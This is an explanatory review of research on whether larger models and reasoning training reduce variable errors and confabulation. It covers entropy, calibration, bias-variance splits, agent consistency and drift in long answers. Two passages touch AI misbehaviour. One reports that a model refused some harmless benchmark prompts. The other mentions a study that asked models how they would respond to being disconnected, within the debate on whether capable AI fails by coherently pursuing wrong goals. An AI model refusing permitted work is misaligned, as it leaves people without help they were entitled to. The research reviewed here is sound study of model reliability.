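Token entropy, the uncertainty over the next token, tends to fall as models grow. *REAL Sampling* (2024) measured it on about nine million tokens of Wikipedia text using the Pythia models. Average entropy fell steadily from the model with 70 million parameters to the one with 6.9 billion, and the smallest model had higher entropy than the largest at 90.2% of positions.

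The paper offers two explanations. The first concerns the training penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 2.3 nats if the model gave that token 10% and 4.6 nats if it gave it 1%. A small model that can't predict the next token therefore gets the lowest average penalty by spreading its probability over many tokens.

The second treats a small model as one that uses less of the preceding text. Suppose a text contains "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally often. A model that uses the first word of each name can predict the second with certainty, so its entropy there is zero. A model that ignores the first word gives "York" and "Angeles" equal probability, so its entropy is 0.69 nats. In this idealised setting, using more context never raises the average entropy.

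A larger model could also have lower token entropy simply because it predicts phrasing better. However, *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that samples varied more in meaning when entropy per token was higher, and that fine-tuning nearly tripled the strength of this relationship.

Gamal Eldin (2026), in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, compared three Llama models on 18 physics tasks at temperature 0.1. Six tasks used standard results, such as how a pendulum's period depends on its length. Another six changed a physical law or constant, and the last six made changes so extreme that the training data was unlikely to cover them. The table gives average token entropy and accuracy.

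| Tasks | 3B model | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard physics | 0.34 nats, 67% right | 0.36 nats, 67% right | 0.09 nats, 100% right |
| Altered physics | 0.36 nats, 17% right | 0.35 nats, 0% right | 0.10 nats, 67% right |
| Extreme alterations | 0.36 nats, 17% right | 0.33 nats, 17% right | 0.10 nats, 17% right |

The largest model had much lower entropy, but all of the drop came between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Entropy fell by about the same amount on every task, including the hardest ones, where all three models got one answer in six right despite a 23-fold difference in size. This is a problem for the argument from stored knowledge. If entropy fell because the model had learned more, it should have fallen most where accuracy improved. The 70B model's entropy was also about as low on tasks it nearly always got wrong as on tasks it always got right.

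The accuracy figures are rough because there were six tasks of each type, so one answer changes the accuracy by 17 percentage points. The study measured token entropy at a very low temperature and averaged it over every token in a response, including tokens that weren't part of the answer. The study doesn't show how often repeated answers would have agreed.

Very small models can have low token entropy even when their answers are inconsistent. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested models of 360 million to 1 billion parameters on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Average token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of dataset and model pair, whether the answers were right or wrong. Mudgal attributes this to small models skipping the reasoning and replying with a word or a letter. Yet the answers often changed when the same model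 was sampled five times at temperature 0.7. In one example, a model with half a billion parameters chose D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but its five samples were D, A, B, D and C.

Those two results are hard to reconcile. A model that gives D a probability above 99.9% should almost never give another answer to the same prompt. The token entropies and the samples may have come from different conditions, or one of the measurements may be wrong, so the experiment only weakly supports the claim that token entropy is useless in small models.

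Mudgal also found that the small model Gemma 3 1B was consistent but often wrong, with near-zero semantic entropy on all five datasets and accuracy between 40% and 65%. When a small model's answers to a question varied, Mudgal passed the question to a larger model. This raised average accuracy by 20.8 percentage points when questions went from Qwen2.5 0.5B to 3B, but by only 3.0 points when they went from SmolLM2 360M to 1.7B. Some of these tests used only 20 questions, so a single answer was worth five points. The results suggest that a larger model can often answer what a smaller one can't, but they don't compare the two models' semantic entropy.

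### Calibration and model size

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it assigns a probability of 80% should be correct. Calibration strengthens the case for scale because it links accuracy to consistency.

On questions with four options, a calibrated model whose most likely option is right 90% of the time must have lower average entropy than one whose most likely option is right 60% of the time. Because both models are calibrated, the average probability of each model's most likely option equals its accuracy. Entropy is never lower than −ln p, where p is the probability of the most likely option, so the less accurate model's average entropy is at least −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats. The more accurate model's average entropy is at most 0.43 nats, which it reaches when the remaining 10% is split evenly among the other three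 options. This reasoning fails for an overconfident model, which can have low entropy at any level of accuracy.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues gave early evidence that calibration improves with model size. They tested Anthropic models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters on BIG Bench, a collection of tasks. The larger models' probabilities matched their accuracy more closely, provided the prompt labelled the answer options with letters. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

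Kadavath and colleagues then studied open-ended questions. They sampled an answer from a model, then asked the same model how likely the answer was to be true, measuring the probability it assigned to "true". Larger models were generally better at judging their answers, and showing a model several of its other samples first also helped. In another experiment, they trained models to predict, before answering, what share of their samples at temperature 1 would be correct. The predictions worked well on the kinds of question used in training but were poorly calibrated on new kinds.

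Most of these models had only been pretrained. Versions further trained on human feedback, as commercial assistants are, looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature, so the 2022 results may not apply to the models people use today.

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) later found a similar trend across a much wider range of models in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They tested 80 models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering subjects from mathematics to law. They measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities, the percentage it stated, and the amount of hedging in its answer. They then calculated the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. For stated percentages, the error fell from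 0.361 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.282 in the 70B version and 0.165 in the 405B version.

The gains levelled off among the larger models, and high accuracy did not guarantee good calibration. The reasoning version of Qwen3 235B answered about 67% of questions correctly, about 15 percentage points below DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, yet its confidence was among the most reliable by all three methods.

The main survey left out semantic entropy because it requires several samples per question. But in a supplementary test, Tao and colleagues sampled ten more answers per question from the Qwen3 family and used the share that agreed with the original answer as a measure of the model's confidence.

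| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Upper limit on average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 25% | 0.334 | 0.628 | 58% |
| 1.7B | 40% | 0.299 | 0.698 | 70% |
| 4B | 53% | 0.258 | 0.735 | 79% |
| 8B | 59% | 0.226 | 0.734 | 81% |
| 14B | 63% | 0.178 | 0.768 | 81% |
| 32B | 70% | 0.082 | 0.817 | 78% |

Agreement became a better guide to correctness as the models grew, much as Kuhn and colleagues had found for semantic entropy. The paper doesn't report average agreement, so the last column is calculated from the published figures. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus the calibration error, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every level of agreement.

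If these models were overconfident throughout, their answers became much more consistent between 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and then hardly changed. Accuracy kept rising, by 17 points from 4B to 32B. Above 4B, then, greater size may have made the models' repeated answers more accurate without making them more consistent. The smallest models' figures are less reliable because the researchers excluded answers that didn't follow the required format. For the 0.6B model, this removed up to 5,000 of about 12,000 questions.

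### Repeated sampling in current models

The best recent evidence on repeated answers comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind paper (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule about letters. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each model answered every prompt six times, without tools and at its provider's default sampling settings.

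The benchmark's main score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of a family's four prompts four times. The researchers estimate this from the six recorded answers to each prompt. If five of the six are right, for example, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no error, so the prompt scores one third. The family's score is the product of its four prompt scores.

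The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the family score. If every answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right 61% of the time. The actual family score is higher because errors cluster on particular prompts. The table shows some results at each model's highest reasoning setting. The third column is the chance that four tries at the same prompt include both right and wrong answers.

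| Model | Right on a single try | Right and wrong answers in four tries | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 0.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 3.2% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 3.8% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 13.1% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 24.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 31.0% | 18.6% |

The bottom three models, which are fast and cheaper, were far less consistent than the top three. Some of their errors look arbitrary. The smallest models accounted for 111 of 132 failures to carry out a simple text procedure. In 42 of the 132, the response reached the correct result but then gave a different final answer. GPT-6.2 Astra almost never switched between right and wrong answers on the same prompt, so nearly all its errors came from prompts it failed every time.

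Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from prompts that a model failed in all six attempts, and half from prompts it sometimes got right. The prompts failed every time may still include confabulations, because the grading recorded only whether each answer was right. A model that wrongly counted five, seven and eight mugs in different attempts would get the same grades as one that wrongly counted five every time.

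Price tier is only a proxy for size, and the models in the table also come from different generations, which can matter as much as the tier. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on the family measure, while Fable 5.1 scored 49.7%. Higher tiers also did not always score higher. Gemini 4 Neon, from Google's middle tier, scored 85.8%, above the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon, though the margins of error overlap. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%, below the lower-tier Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.6%, partly because Opus refused some harmless prompts.

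The prompts are not typical either. The researchers kept only those that at least one earlier model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. The results are therefore better evidence of whether models perform simple tasks reliably than of whether they make up facts.

Extra reasoning made many of the models more consistent. Kelly and colleagues compared each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings and found that the higher setting mainly helped models succeed more reliably on prompts they could already get right occasionally. GPT-6.2 Astra got at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of prompts at both settings, but the chance of a mix of right and wrong answers fell from 7.2% to 0.4%. Its family score rose from 74.3% to 92.4%, although it used only about 200 reasoning tokens per answer at the higher setting. Even at the low setting, it scored well above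 Claude Haiku 5.5 at its maximum, so differences in reasoning budget don't explain the whole gap between tiers.

The benefit depended on the task and the model. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 32.3 points overall, while Gemini 4 Neon's score was essentially unchanged.

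## The case that scale does not remove variable errors

A larger model can make far fewer errors than a smaller one and still err unpredictably. Some researchers argue that scale removes the errors a model makes every time faster than those that vary from sample to sample. Their evidence comes from repeated answers to exam questions, repeated runs of AI agents, and long answers in which one bad choice can lead to others.

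### Dividing error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. One of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had suggested in 2023 that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent, or more of a "hot mess". To test this on language models, they split a model's error into two parts:

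Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance is how much the individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both quantities summed over a set of questions:

Error-incoherence = Σ Variance / Σ Error

The measure is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time, and 1 if all the error comes from variation between samples. Statisticians usually use this split to describe what happens when they retrain a model on different data, but Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and questioned it repeatedly.

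Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and a model answers A in six of ten samples and B in the other four. For the Brier score, one of the error measures in the paper, an answer of A counts as the probabilities (1, 0) and an answer of B as (0, 1), with the unused options left out. The average answer is then (0.6, 0.4). The squared bias is the squared distance from this average to the correct answer, 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The variance is the average squared distance of the ten answers from their mean, 0.48. The total error is the sum of the two, 0.80, and 60% of it is variance.

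When every sample names a single option, the Brier variance equals the chance that two randomly drawn samples disagree, and the total error equals twice the share of wrong answers. The variance therefore measures something close to semantic entropy. Error-incoherence differs because it divides the variance by the total error.

The paper's main results use KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

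Error = KL(y ‖ f̄) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f)

Here y is the correct answer, f is the model's answer in one sample, and f̄ is the geometric mean of the model's answers, rescaled to add up to one. KL(y ‖ f̄) replaces the squared bias, and the average of KL(f̄ ‖ f) is the variance. With single-letter answers, the geometric mean lies very close to the most common answer, so this version attributes nearly all the error in the A-and-B example to variance, instead of 60%. Hägele and colleagues found similar trends with both measures, but the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

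They took at least 30 samples per question on several kinds of task:

- GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge, both multiple choice;
- SWE-bench, in which a model fixes problems in real software and automated tests check the result;
- questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and all with reasoning. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers put ten sets of example questions before each question and took three samples with each set. Some of the variance therefore came from changes to the prompt, whereas semantic entropy measures variation across answers to the same prompt.

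### Model size and question difficulty

The Qwen3 models offer a fairly clean test of scale because they share a design and all can reason. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them, as a proxy for difficulty. Accuracy rose with model size in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions, but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy.

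Squared bias fell with model size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones. Variance therefore made up a growing share of the remaining error on the hardest questions, even though it was still falling.

Tan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Variable errors became much rarer in larger Qwen2.5 and Llama models while consistent errors did not, which would make variance a shrinking share of total error. But their main result comes from SciQ, a set of science exam questions that may be closer to the easy end of MMLU, where Hägele and colleagues also found that error-incoherence fell with size. The two results may therefore be compatible. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that larger Qwen3 models were more accurate and changed their answers less when questions were reworded.

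Results for other models were mixed. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on both MMLU and GPQA, and for Llama 3 on GPQA but not on MMLU. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 sometimes gave answers that the researchers' software couldn't read. The software scored these as if the model had given every option equal probability. This choice affected the KL and Brier results differently, so small trends in those two families are hard to interpret.

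The way the researchers grouped the questions may also exaggerate the trend. The 32B model probably reasoned longest on questions where its own answers varied, so the hardest group could contain an unusually large number of them. Reasoning lengths were correlated across model sizes, which reduces this problem but doesn't rule it out.

### When error-incoherence and semantic entropy disagree

Error-incoherence can rise while variance falls, as the earlier comparison of two hypothetical models suggested. This example shows it with the published Brier measure instead of a simplified one. Two models each answer the same 200 questions many times. The smaller model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, and the larger model has a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.10.

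| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets right | 110 | 155 |
| Questions with one right and one wrong answer across samples | 80, right half the time | 45, right two-thirds of the time |
| Questions with the same wrong answer every time | 10 | 0 |
| Squared bias | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Variance | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Wrong answers | 25% | 7.5% |
| Average semantic entropy | 0.28 nats | 0.14 nats |
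| Error-incoherence | 40% | 67% |

The larger model is wrong less than a third as often, and its semantic entropy is half as high. Its error-incoherence is still higher, because squared bias fell by five-sixths while variance fell by only half.

Semantic entropy covers all of a model's answers and requires no answer key, while error-incoherence describes only the errors that remain. Error-incoherence can still be useful, because it shows that repeated sampling would catch more of the larger model's remaining errors.

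### Small networks that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they controlled the training. They trained small neural networks to imitate an optimiser, an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function had four dimensions and a single minimum. The networks ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters and learned from thousands of the optimiser's recorded paths.

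At each of the test's 2,048 steps, a network wrote its next move as a string of digits, and the program added that move to the current position. The researchers repeated this from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the minimum, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

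This is weak evidence about confabulation. The networks always output the most likely digit, so repeating a run from the same starting point should have produced the same path. The variance came from differences between starting points, not from repeated sampling. The smaller networks also tended to get stuck partway, which lowered their variance, so part of the difference between them and the larger networks reflects their failure to follow the path.

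### Reasoning length, reasoning budgets and averaging

When Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by average reasoning length, errors were more variable (higher error-incoherence) on questions with longer reasoning, across the models and tasks they measured. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger ones were more accurate. Length also predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

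Question difficulty could explain this, since models may reason longer about harder questions, and accuracy did fall as reasoning length increased. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the samples for each GPQA question at that question's median reasoning length. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same. They found a similar pattern on SWE-bench when they compared attempts with fewer and more actions.

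One critic on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, suggested that this could still be a property of the questions. Short lines of reasoning may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while long ones can be found for several. This is a good objection because the researchers only observed these differences in length, so the experiment shows that long reasoning accompanies variable errors but not that it causes them.

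When the researchers instead raised the reasoning budget in the models' settings, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be mainly a sign that a model is struggling, while a larger budget gives it more chances to correct itself. The budget's effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long reasoning.

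Averaging several answers, known as ensembling, reduced variance more predictably. The researchers sampled o4-mini 320 times on each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities it gave to the options in groups of up to 32 samples. Averaging left bias unchanged but reduced variance in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers averaged, because deviations in different directions partly cancel out.

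For the larger model in the table, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.10 to 0.025 and leave the squared bias at 0.05, so error-incoherence would fall from 67% to 33%. Users can therefore get steadier output without a larger model, but generating four answers costs about four times as much as generating one. Averaging is also impractical when an agent takes actions that it can't undo.

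### Objections and revisions

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, correctly pointed out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost completely "incoherent" despite making hardly any errors. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would still be safer than one with consistent errors, because any unintended behaviour would differ from one run to the next. That is a reason to care about error-incoherence when predicting how AI systems will fail, but it doesn't measure how often they confabulate.

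RobertM also accused the paper of selective emphasis, because in most experiments larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more coherent. For example, Gemma 3's error-incoherence on MMLU fell with model size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the balance of evidence depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that two of the paper's three main comparisons showed a clear increase in incoherence.

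However, one of those two comparisons is the optimiser experiment. The other is a survey in which a few people ranked AI models, humans, other organisms and organisations by intelligence, and a few others ranked them by coherence. Only the remaining comparison involves language models answering questions, and its results were mixed. RobertM's objection therefore holds for confabulation.

The researchers accepted some of the criticism. They replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in many places to make clear that they measured only the make-up of a model's errors. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, which the team had written more hastily than the paper. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues describe "an inconsistent relationship" between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence. They call the link with longer reasoning and action their most robust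 finding. But their abstract for the ICLR conference still highlights that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings".

Another LessWrong critic argued that the measure combines several kinds of failure. During a long task, an agent might lose track of an earlier instruction, fail to look up something it needed, or weigh its priorities badly. The critic suggested repeating the relevant information just before the point of failure to see whether the agent still fails, but reported no results.

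A model's answers to a GPQA exam question may vary because it sometimes makes an arithmetic error, misreads an option or guesses at a fact it never learned. All of these count as variance, but more stored knowledge would directly fix only the guess. The finding that larger models still make variable errors on hard questions is therefore not good evidence that they lack facts.

### Repeated runs of AI agents

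AI agents use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, so small differences have more chances to affect the result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model ran five times on 165 GAIA tasks, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. All the models often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on another. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, so their runs differ more.

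Another explanation is how they scored consistency. Each task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, but only 0.04 if three succeed and two fail. A weak model that nearly always fails can therefore appear more consistent than a strong one that usually succeeds. Like Kelly and colleagues' grades, the score also doesn't show whether the wrong answers matched.

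Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, which left only technical sources of variation, such as rounding differences that depend on how busy a server is. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so they ran at their providers' defaults, which may have made some of the newer and larger models vary more. The study shows that capable agents are still unreliable, but it gives little evidence on whether size makes wrong answers more arbitrary.

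### Variation in long answers

In a long answer, each new sentence depends on what the model has already written. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied whether scale reduces the resulting build-up of errors. They compared two quantities:

- the model's average entropy per token while it writes its own text;
- its log loss on human text, which is the average of the −log p training penalty over the tokens that the human writer used.

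The two should match if a model is as uncertain as it ought to be. Higher entropy means the model's own writing is more erratic than its predictions of human writing justify.

Cao and colleagues found that entropy rose as the models wrote more, while log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. A model trains on human text, but when it writes, it continues its own. An odd word or claim becomes part of the context and makes the next choice harder, so even a model that rarely goes wrong at any one step can drift after hundreds of steps.

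They measured the average mismatch over continuations of up to 1,024 tokens, using Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems. The models ranged from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. For each model family, they fitted a power law in which the mismatch is proportional to the number of parameters raised to some exponent. An exponent of zero means size makes no difference, and a more negative exponent means the mismatch shrinks faster as models grow.

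| Model families | Articles and stories | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Pythia | about 0 | about −0.2 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |

For articles and stories, larger Llama 2 and Pythia models drifted about as much as smaller ones. In Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, an exponent of −0.13 means a model ten times larger has a mismatch about 26% smaller. Halving the mismatch would take a model about 200 times larger, or about seven times larger for code, where the exponent is −0.35.

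The researchers think this happens because ordinary text contains more rare items than code does. In their simplified theory, a model goes wrong when it produces a token that it saw only once in training. They assume that the frequency of the r-th most common token is proportional to 1/r^α. The chance of producing such a token is then proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. For text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps, because it keeps bringing in new rare items. For code, α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33.

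This resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays that appear only once in the training data. The predictions were close to the measured values, but three datasets are too few to establish the relationship. The companies behind most of these models don't disclose their training data, so newer families could have improved because of better data instead of size.

These results suggest that in a long answer, such as a biography, a larger model may start with better facts but still drift at a similar rate. A one-sentence answer leaves much less room for drift. Because the study measured token entropy, some of the drift may be in wording rather than facts.

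Cao and colleagues also mainly tested models that had only been pretrained. Lowering the temperature reduces entropy, and so does instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Both also increase log loss, because the model gives less probability to some of what people write. The largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy. Assistants may therefore write long, steady answers even though the underlying problem remains. Cao and colleagues proved that a method could in principle remove the mismatch without raising log loss, but it is too slow to use in practice.

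Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, estimated how often factual claims were unsupported at the start of a long response and how much that rate had grown by the end. The table gives results for four Qwen3 models on the LongFact++ benchmark, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative increase by the end | Unsupported claims at the end |
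|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| 4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% |
| 32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

The figures suggest that larger models still become noticeably less accurate as their answers get longer, but they don't support Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. The 32B model makes fewer unsupported claims at the end of its answers than the 0.6B model makes at the start. The relative increase in its rate of unsupported claims is large mainly because the rate starts low. The rate rose by about 23 percentage points for the 4B model and 17 for the 32B model.

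Chakrabarti also compared smaller Qwen3 models' token probabilities with those of the 32B model. The gap between the two sets of probabilities has an average size and a spread across the possible next tokens. The spread's share of the squared gap rose from 31% in the 1.7B model to 49% in the 14B model, but as with error-incoherence, both parts shrank. This share describes variation between possible tokens at one point in a text, so it doesn't measure how much complete answers differ when a user asks the same question again.

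In the same study, the average semantic entropy of the first unsupported claim in a run fell from 0.37 nats in the 0.6B model to 0.26 in the 8B model. For unsupported claims that immediately followed another, it fell from 0.26 to 0.17. Unsupported claims in this model family generally became less variable as the models grew, which counts against the idea that the errors remaining in larger models are mostly arbitrary.

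The lower entropy of the follow-on claims may reflect the text before them. For example, if a biography has already named the wrong university, the model may consistently add that university's city. The choice of university could still have been arbitrary, so resampling whole biographies might reveal an error that resampling only the later sentence would miss.

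## The case that reasoning training reduces variation and confabulation

A model that answers immediately picks a date or a name within its first few tokens. A reasoning model can first write down related facts, compare candidate answers and correct mistakes. People who expect reasoning training to reduce confabulation think these steps make separate samples converge on the same answer. One chain of thought may start from the right candidate and another from a wrong one, but both should reach the right answer if they include the same check.

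This argument is strongest when the answer follows from the question. If a train leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 95 minutes, a model that first guesses 16:15 can add the numbers again and get 16:25. But reasoning can't supply a stranger's birthday if the model never stored the date, and each chain of reasoning may end in a different guess. Many factual questions fall between these cases, because a model may have stored a fact and still fail to produce it when asked directly.

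### Variation within a chain and between chains

It is easy to measure the wrong kind of uncertainty in a reasoning model. Let X be the question, R the chain of thought and A the final answer, with answers grouped by meaning. The entropy of the answers then has two parts:

H(A | X) = H(A | X, R) + I(A; R | X)

The left-hand side is the uncertainty about what the model will answer when asked the question afresh. Semantic entropy estimates it if each sampled answer has its own new chain. H(A | X, R) is the average uncertainty that remains once a chain is complete. The mutual information, I(A; R | X), measures how much the answer depends on which chain the model wrote. It is the average of log [p(a | x, r) / p(a | x)], and splitting that logarithm into two terms gives the formula.

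Suppose a user asks for the year of a treaty, and the model writes one of two chains of thought before answering. After the first chain, it answers 1848 with probability 97% and 1849 with probability 3%, and after the second, the probabilities are reversed. The table compares a model that writes no chain, one that writes each chain half the time, and one that writes the first chain 90% of the time.

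| | No chain | Chains equally likely | First chain 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of answering 1848 | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| Entropy just before the answer, H(A \| X, R) | 0.69 nats | 0.13 nats | 0.13 nats |
| Dependence on the chain, I(A; R \| X) | 0 | 0.56 nats | 0.24 nats |
| Semantic entropy, H(A \| X) | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats | 0.37 nats |

The second model has far lower token entropy at the answer than the first, but a user who asked both models repeatedly would see the same even split between 1848 and 1849. Only the third model answers more consistently, and its token entropy at the answer is no lower than the second model's. The claim that reasoning training reduces variation is about the bottom row, so the token probabilities of a finished answer can't confirm or refute it. A lower figure in that row also doesn't make the answer true. If the treaty dates from 1849, the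 third model is wrong most often, even though its answers vary least.

### Problems a model can work out

Some researchers track how uncertainty about the answer changes while a model writes a single chain. This uncertainty starts at the semantic entropy, and by the end of the chain it has fallen on average by the mutual information between the chain and the answer. A steep fall can therefore mean that the answer depends heavily on the chain. In the example with two equally likely chains, entropy drops from 0.69 to 0.13 nats along both, but only one makes the right year more likely.

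Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, asked when a fall in entropy accompanies a rise in the probability of the correct answer. They tested sixteen open-weight models on two sets of arithmetic word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), science questions (ARC) and competition algebra (MATH). At several points along each reasoning chain, they sampled continuations to estimate the probabilities of the possible answers. They then correlated the entropy of those answers with −log p, where p is the probability of the correct one. A correlation near 1 means that the correct answer usually became more probable as the model became more certain, and a negative correlation means that it usually became less probable. The table gives the average correlation for five of the models.

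| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | −0.32 | 0.34 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, pretrained only | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.78 | −0.77 |

Instruction tuning nearly always strengthened the link, and so did fine-tuning in a controlled experiment. This supports part of the argument for reasoning training, since reasoning chains can only converge on the right answer if they tend to move towards it.

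The evidence for reasoning training itself is much thinner. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues conclude that models optimised for reasoning have the strongest link, but they classed only one of the sixteen models as trained with reinforcement learning. That model is distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it is a smaller model trained on R1's output. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 14B, twice its size, had a higher correlation on all four datasets. On MATH, the distilled model tended to become more certain as it moved away from the correct answer. The researchers attribute weak results on MATH to problems beyond a model's ability, but that hardly explains why an ordinary Llama model of similar size did so much better.

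Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Training*, came closer to measuring the bottom row of the earlier table. They had GPT-3.5 write three separate chains of thought for each question, then revise each chain over further rounds, and they computed semantic entropy over the three answers in every round. Entropy generally fell over the rounds. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, it fell steadily for some but rose steadily, changed direction or stayed the same for others. Where it rose, a correct answer sometimes became wrong.

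With three samples, the entropy can take only three values: zero if all the answers agree, 0.92 bits if two agree, and 1.58 bits if all differ. One changed answer can therefore cause a large jump, so some of the rises may be due to chance.

More rounds of revision did not always help. When Wu and colleagues made the model revise a fixed number of times, accuracy on AQuA peaked at 67.3% and fell to 62.6% by the fifth round. Accuracy reached 71.3% by the fifth round when they instead stopped as soon as two of the three answers agreed, and otherwise told the model to try a different approach.

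The benefit of writing out steps also depended on the task. On six sets of arithmetic problems, a prompt to think step by step raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy from 46% to 77%. On two sets of commonsense questions, the average fell from 70% to 69%. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning can't make up for knowledge missing from a model's pretraining data. However, GPT-3.5 had no reasoning training, so these results reflect prompting alone and may understate the benefit of training.

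### Recalling stored facts

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found a similar divide in a model built to reason. They gave 270 questions to DeepSeek R1-32B, another distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning early, so that it continued. When it reasoned for about 220 tokens instead of answering immediately, its accuracy rose from 27% to 56% on mathematics but only from 51% to 53% on factual questions.

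Reasoning did help the model judge its factual answers. Its stated percentage confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.66 when it replied immediately and 0.84 after about 220 tokens of reasoning, close to the 0.89 for semantic entropy. Podolak and Verma think reasoning helps because the chain brings out competing answers, and the stated confidence then reflects how much they compete. To support this, they gave only the chain to a second model, GPT-4o-mini. With long chains, GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty about the answer detected errors with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence.

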